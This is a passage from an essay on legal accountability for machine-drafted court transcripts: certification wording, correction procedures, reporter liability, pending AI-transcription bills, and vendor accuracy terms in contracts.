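None of these certificates includes a statement that the signer listened to the whole recording. Federal courts already use a similar statement when a reporter files a recording of a plea or sentencing instead of a transcript. The reporter signs a form, vLex's *Certificate of Official Court Reporter*, that includes the words "I have played back the recording". Adding this statement to the certificate for a machine-drafted transcript would take almost no effort, and playback records could confirm that it was true. Reporters can honestly believe that an inaccurate transcript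 is accurate, but they are unlikely to be honestly mistaken about having played a three-hour recording.

Ohio's "as transcribed by me" is an awkward fit for machine drafts. A reporter who corrects the software's text could argue that this counts as transcribing, much as stenographers certify text that software converted from their keystrokes. It would be clearer to have the reporter certify that they checked the text against the audio. (Lawrence County, where Tina Riedel corrects machine drafts, is in a different appellate district.)

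The title page of a federal transcript must also show how it was produced. The guide's examples include computer-aided transcription and "transcript produced by transcription service", but not speech recognition. A firm could truthfully use the second description whether its staff typed every word or corrected a machine draft. Adding an example for machine drafts would fix this.

### A firm that edited under a reporter's signature

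New Mexico's regulator of court reporters, the Board Governing the Recording of Judicial Proceedings, dealt with a similar problem in *Advisory Opinion 2001-1* (2001). The opinion concerns a reporter who took a deposition as a subcontractor for a court reporting firm. The reporter's transcript included every "uh-huh", nod and interrupted question. The firm edited the transcript and sent it out under the reporter's signature.

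In one passage, a lawyer asked "Were you able to work at all", the witness answered "Huh-uh", and the lawyer went on, "while you were doing that -- no?" The firm turned this into one complete question followed by "No." Elsewhere it replaced nods with "Yes." The firm said the result was easier to read and that joining broken questions saved its customers money.

The board didn't choose between the two styles of editing, although it warned that joining questions could misrepresent what the witness knew. It said much more firmly that reporters should not certify a transcript unless they produced it themselves or somebody verified it under their "direction and control". A firm that changes the text after the reporter certifies it violates the board's code of ethics.

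With a machine draft, the outside text comes before the reporter's work instead of after it, but the reporter who signs is still vouching for words that someone or something else chose. Under the board's test, a reporter could sign a machine draft after properly verifying it, but an agency could not run a grammar tool over the transcript after the reporter has signed, however small the changes. The opinion doesn't define verification, so it is unclear whether reading the text while sampling the audio would be enough.

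The board also advised firms and reporters to settle these matters in their contracts before taking a job. This is still good advice, particularly for a reporter who may not know that an agency uses AI to polish its transcripts.

### How a certified transcript gets corrected

Under the Court Reporters Act (28 U.S.C. § 753), a federal court treats a certified transcript as "prima facie a correct statement" of what happened, meaning the court accepts it until someone shows that it is wrong. This presumption covers transcripts certified by a reporter or by another person designated to produce the record. A machine-drafted transcript that a designated transcriber certifies therefore starts with the same standing as a stenographer's.

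The presumption doesn't prevent corrections. In *United States v. Carter*, a 1965 appeal ruling published on OpenJurist, the transcript had a detective saying "where Bob" when the reporter's notes had "whereupon". The reporter explained that he had misread his indistinct notes while dictating. The trial judge decided to tell the jury about the error, refused the defense's request for a mistrial and gave the lawyers more time for closing arguments. The appeal court rejected the claim that this had violated the Act.

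The reporter had filled in words that fit, as speech recognition does with a cough or a mumble. He could correct the error because he still had his notes, and he said any other reporter would read them the same way. Correcting a machine draft requires the recording, which a party can't always get. Federal policy opens a stenographer's original notes to public inspection, but backup recordings that reporters make for their own convenience are their personal property, and the public generally has no right to them. If a reporter used a backup recording to produce a machine draft, a party might be able to inspect the shorthand, which few people can read, but not hear the audio used to make the draft. A court that allows such drafts should require reporters to file the audio too.

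States have their own procedures for correcting transcripts. Under Indiana's *Rule 32. Correction Or Modification Of Clerk's Record Or Transcript*, any party can ask the trial court to decide whether a transcript accurately shows what happened. The trial court can correct the transcript until the reply brief, the last brief in the appeal, is due. After that, the party needs the appeal court's permission. The trial court either confirms the transcript or orders a correction, which goes to the appeal court as a supplemental transcript labeled as corrected. In Missouri, the trial court settles the text if the parties can't agree on it within a reasonable time.

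If a federal transcript is unavailable, OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 10* allows the person appealing to replace it with a statement of the evidence, prepared from the best available means, including memory.

These procedures work well enough when a party has spotted the error and can play the audio, but they don't require anyone to look for errors. In *Williams*, the transcript reached the appeal judges with speakers still mislabeled, even though the parties could have used Rule 32.

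### What a reporter risks

A court can dismiss a reporter for bad transcripts. Federal reporters serve at the pleasure of their court. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *CJD 05-03* (2023) allows only the chief judge of a district to reassign, correct, discipline or terminate its official reporters. State regulators can also act against a reporter's license, but this is less of a threat to freelancers in states without licensing.

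The most specific federal penalties are for lateness. A reporter who delivers an appeal transcript late can't charge the full fee, and a court can make the reporter pay for a substitute in the courtroom while finishing it. The guide's chapter on transcripts has no matching deduction for errors, so the reporter is paid the same for a page with a missing "not" as for a perfect one. Lateness is much easier to prove than an error, but this difference gives a reporter close to a deadline a financial reason to hurry the final check.

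In Indiana, a late transcript can hurt the person appealing even more than the reporter. The reporter has 45 days to file the transcript, unless the appeal court grants an extension. If the reporter misses the deadline, the person appealing has seven days to ask for an order compelling delivery. Otherwise, the court may dismiss the appeal.

A litigant can also sue the court reporter. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), a case about a reporter who failed to produce a transcript, the U.S. Supreme Court held that court reporters don't share judges' absolute immunity from claims for damages. Suing over a wrong word would be harder, because the litigant would have to show that the reporter was at fault and that the word changed the outcome.

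### Rules written with AI in mind

The rules described so far apply to machine drafts only because they apply to all transcripts. Minnesota came closer than most states to writing a rule specifically for machine drafts. In January 2026, representatives of the Minnesota Association of Verbatim Captioners and Reporters testified to a legislative commission about AI and court records (Minnesota Legislature, *Minutes*, 2026). The Minnesota Legislature's draft bill *Human Oversight in Creation of Official Verbatim Court Records* would have required a qualified court reporter to check and certify any official record made with AI.

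The draft would have required the reporter's certificate to name the AI tool and the court to keep a record of who checked the output and how. These are its most useful provisions, because they would let an appeal judge find out how a suspicious transcript was produced.

The draft law's duty to check is weaker than it looks. It allows either "real-time monitoring or post-process review". In experiments, live correction has removed far fewer errors than review with replay, though the tasks were very different. A law shouldn't treat the two as equal without better evidence. The draft law also requires the reporter to verify that the text reflects the "intent" of the proceedings, which a reporter can't reliably know.

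If the AI's output and the human-verified record differ, the draft gives precedence to the human-verified record. This would stop a party from using the raw machine text to attack a properly corrected transcript. But the clause covers an "AI-generated output, transcript, or recording", and someone could read "recording" as including the court's ordinary audio. In that case, a transcript containing an error the reviewer missed would take precedence over the audio that proves the error. The drafters probably meant only AI-generated material, but a future version should make clear that the original audio can be used to correct the certified text.

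The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5155* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *SF 5303* (2026) show that legislators introduced the proposal in both chambers on May 16, 2026. Both versions went to committee, but the session ended on May 18. The Insights Association's *Minnesota Bills Targeting Automated Decision Systems and Research Data Privacy Defeated* (2026) reports that two other bills died when the session ended, and the transcript bills almost certainly died too. Supporters would have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

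The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) would require a study but no particular kind of review, and it would impose no duties on courts or vendors. Its task force would consider whether AI-assisted records should carry a permanent label and data showing the tool, its version and every change it made. None of the task force's 11 members from outside the federal government could work for or receive money from an AI company. This should limit vendors' influence, but the bill doesn't exclude people whose income depends on stenography, and it reserves a seat for a member of a record-making profession's association.

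The bill also defines automatic speech recognition as technology that works "without using artificial intelligence", which would exclude nearly every current system. The mistake probably wouldn't matter, because a separate definition covers AI speech-to-text. The bill's sponsors introduced it in both chambers on March 19, 2026. In June, LegisLetter's *H.R. 7997* (2026) still showed the House version in the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027.

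California's change, already in force, concerns recording rather than AI. In the August 2026 opinion, Guerrero held that courts must provide an official verbatim record on request to civil litigants who can't afford a private reporter. If no official reporter is available, the court must record the hearing electronically, despite a statute that generally forbids this in larger civil cases. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court relied on its common-law power to help poor litigants, not on the constitution. According to the post, the opinion includes a warning to the Legislature not to try to overturn it.

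Court reporters' organizations told the court that recordings are less accurate than a reporter's record. Guerrero declined to compare the two, writing that a recording is "better than no record at all" and that standard procedures and safeguards should reduce the risk. This is a strong answer when someone would otherwise have nothing to show an appeal judge, but it doesn't settle who should type up the recording, whether software may write the first draft, or what a reviewer must do before signing.

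*California's court recording mandate leaves questions unanswered* (Moghtaderi, 2026) lists affordability among the unresolved issues, along with disability accommodations and whether a recording alone gives people meaningful access to justice. The typing may be more manageable than the number of hearings suggests. California has had about a million family, probate and larger civil hearings a year with no verbatim record. If 1% of them led to a one-hour transcript, and each transcript took four hours to type, typing them all would take 40,000 hours a year, or roughly 22 full-time jobs. The 1% is an assumption, but at that rate the state could afford careful review.

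Courts have started to respond to the ruling. On August 14, Santa Clara's presiding judge withdrew an order that allowed recording only in cases involving fundamental liberty interests. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rescission of General Order Regarding Electronic Recording in Specified Proceedings* (2026) confirms that the court will follow the ruling.

The European Union's AI Act may not impose its strictest duties on court transcription. The Act treats AI as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to facts. Its preamble excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that don't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymizing judgments. Transcribing a hearing seems administrative, although a wrong word can affect a case. Ireland's tool is harder to classify than an ordinary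 transcription program because it helps judges find testimony in long recordings, which is closer to researching facts.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind, so a court should check which date applies before buying a system. The Act doesn't cover England and Wales, where ministers have promised human review but haven't specified what it must include.

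### Accuracy promises and contract terms

A vendor's advertised accuracy is useful to a court only if the contract specifies how to measure it and what happens when the vendor falls short. eScribers tells courts that they are paying for "100% accuracy" and advertises a rate of more than 99.9%. At exactly 99.9%, an hour of 9,000 words would have nine errors, fewer than the 45 that English Crown Court contracts allow. But eScribers doesn't explain how it counts errors, whether wrong speaker labels count, or who compared the transcripts with the audio.

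The company also argues that courts "do not need to know every detail of how technology is used". This is reasonable if it refers to the programming, but a court does need to know whether software wrote the draft and whether a person listened to the whole recording, because these facts affect which errors are likely to remain.

Vendors commonly supply business software "as is", without promising error-free results. Their contracts also tend to exclude indirect losses and cap liability at the fees the customer paid over a set period, often a year. Suppose an agency pays $3,000 a year for speech recognition, and an error in a draft leads to $40,000 in legal costs. With a one-year cap, the agency could recover at most $3,000 from the vendor, and probably nothing if the contract made the agency responsible for checking the output.

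Under such terms, an advertised accuracy of 99% gives the buyer little protection. The terms aren't necessarily unfair, because a vendor that charges a few dollars an hour can't insure every lawsuit in which someone uses its software, and it can't control whether the customer listens to the audio.

Public buyers can negotiate for more. The English contracts set an accuracy target, which at least gives the court something to enforce. Federal policy holds outside transcribers to the same format, deadline and fee rules as the court's own reporters, but those rules don't set an accuracy percentage.

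A workable clause would let the court check random samples and reduce the fee when they contain too many errors. For example, ten minutes of testimony has about 1,500 words. A transcript that is 99.5% accurate would average 7.5 errors in that sample, and one that is 99% accurate would average 15. If the court reduced the fee whenever it found 13 or more, a firm that exactly met the 99.5% target would lose money on about 4% of samples through bad luck. A firm with twice as many errors would escape on about 27%. (These figures assume that errors are scattered at random, but in practice they bunch together where the audio is poor.)

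The contract should also require a separate count of errors that change the meaning. It should guarantee access to the audio for as long as an appeal is possible, and require the vendor to disclose when it changes the software, since an update could introduce errors the reviewers haven't learned to look for.

### Where the loss falls

Suppose a mother in a custody case testifies, "I did not leave him alone that night." The speech recognition software drops "not". An agency editor misses the omission, a court reporter certifies the transcript, and the mother appeals. The consequences of the error depend largely on when somebody notices it.

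| When someone notices | What it takes to fix | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| During the agency's review | Replaying a few seconds of audio | The agency, in staff time |
| After certification, early in the appeal | A motion, a trial court order and a corrected transcript | The mother, in legal fees and delay |
| After the appeal court rules against her | An attempt to reopen the appeal | The mother, who may not succeed |
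| Never | Nothing | The mother |

The court may make the reporter correct the transcript without extra pay, and the reporter's reputation may suffer. The agency could lose the court's business. The vendor may never hear about the error. The court spends time on the motion, but it still saves money if most machine-drafted transcripts cause no trouble.

A lawsuit could shift some of the mother's loss to the reporter, the agency or the vendor, but each claim would be difficult. She has no contract with the vendor, and she may not have one with the agency if the court ordered the transcript. To win against the reporter, she would have to show that the appeal judges would have decided differently with the "not" in place. The agency might have promised to cover the court's losses, but that wouldn't necessarily give the mother any money.

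The person with the least control over how a transcript is produced can bear the largest loss from an error in it. Naming a responsible signer doesn't change this unless the signer or their employer also pays to correct the error.

### Whether the signer should take the blame

Stenographers and vendors agree that a person must answer for the transcript, but they disagree about who is qualified to do it. In *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the stenographers' association NCRA quotes an American Bar Association task force's view that shifting legal responsibility to a computer or an algorithm isn't appropriate. It adds that a stenographer certifies first-hand knowledge as a witness to the proceedings. It also points out that a court may be unable to subpoena a transcriber who lives overseas, which would make it much harder to find out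 how an error happened.

NCRA also argues that a transcript prepared by anyone other than the person who recorded the hearing doesn't comply with Rule 80 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. This seems to overstate the rule. Under the rule, a party "may" prove stenographically reported testimony with a transcript certified by the person who reported it. Other kinds of proof aren't banned, and the Court Reporters Act expressly allows electronic recording.

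A letter signed by the presidents of the National Court Reporters Association and the Kentucky Court Reporters Association points out that if someone questions a transcript three years later, the appeal court needs to know which speech recognition engine produced the draft and who was responsible for certifying it. The letter concludes that certified stenographers should have that responsibility. But a digital reporter could keep the same information, so the need for it doesn't show that only stenographers should certify transcripts.

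Digital reporting has some support within the profession. In *Why Certification Matters for Court Reporters to Safeguard Justice*, Andrea Wecker (2026), a certified court reporter, argues that professional certification protects the record whether it comes from stenography, voice writing or digital reporting. Wecker means the reporter's credential, not the certificate on a particular transcript. A court that wants careful transcripts needs both the credential, which shows that the reporter once passed a test, and the certificate, which is a promise about the particular hearing.

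Vendors also point to the shortage of reporters. Verbit's *Court transcript requirements by state* (2026) claims that about 1,100 stenographers retire each year in the United States while only 200 new court reporters enter the field. But the Davis Vanguard reported that Los Angeles reporters counted 359 new licenses in California alone in 2025, so Verbit's figure may be out of date or may leave out voice writers. A shortage is a reason to use machine drafts, but it doesn't justify being less strict about errors in them.

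The main objection to relying on the signer is that the process can make errors very hard to catch and then leave the signer with the blame. Evidence on priming and automation bias supports this objection. Federal policy adds to the pressure by calling it "highly undesirable" to mark speech as inaudible and allowing transcribers to do so only when transcribing the words is impossible. This encourages transcribers to try harder, but it may also encourage them to accept the software's guess when the audio doesn't support it.

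The objection is much weaker for errors that anyone who listened would notice. A reporter who leaves the prosecution's closing argument under the judge's name can't plausibly blame priming. A certificate that promises only accuracy doesn't help a court tell whether a missed error resulted from a bad process or from a signer who didn't do the work.

A reporter can refuse to certify a transcript if the audio is missing, the deadline leaves no time to listen, or the agency has changed the text. New Mexico's board advises reporters to turn down work if they are uncomfortable with a firm's policies. A shortage of reporters also gives experienced ones some bargaining power, since a court would struggle to replace them.

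But refusal only helps with problems the reporter knows about, and the most dangerous error is one the reporter has listened to and believes is correct. A freelancer who refuses may also lose an agency's work, and a court employee who misses a deadline may face discipline, while the person appealing waits for a transcript. A reporter who needs the income might reasonably decide that a draft is probably good enough.

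Rules and contracts would be fairer if they held each party responsible for what it controls. The reporter controls whether they listen to the whole recording, replay doubtful passages and mark words they can't make out. The court or agency controls the deadline, the audio quality and whether a second person checks the work. The vendor controls the software and knows when it changes. Disciplining a reporter who skips the listening makes sense, but punishing one who did everything the court asked and still missed an error that read naturally is unlikely to prevent the next error.

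When responsibility is divided, everyone may treat it as someone else's, as the police typists and officers did when each thought the other was checking. Keeping one signer avoids this, because a litigant with a complaint knows whom to ask. The court can keep a single signer and still pay for correcting errors in transcripts it chose to have drafted by machine, without making the litigant prove that anyone was careless. It could then recover the money from an agency or vendor that broke its contract. Paying for corrections would also give the court a financial reason to find out how many errors its reviewers miss.
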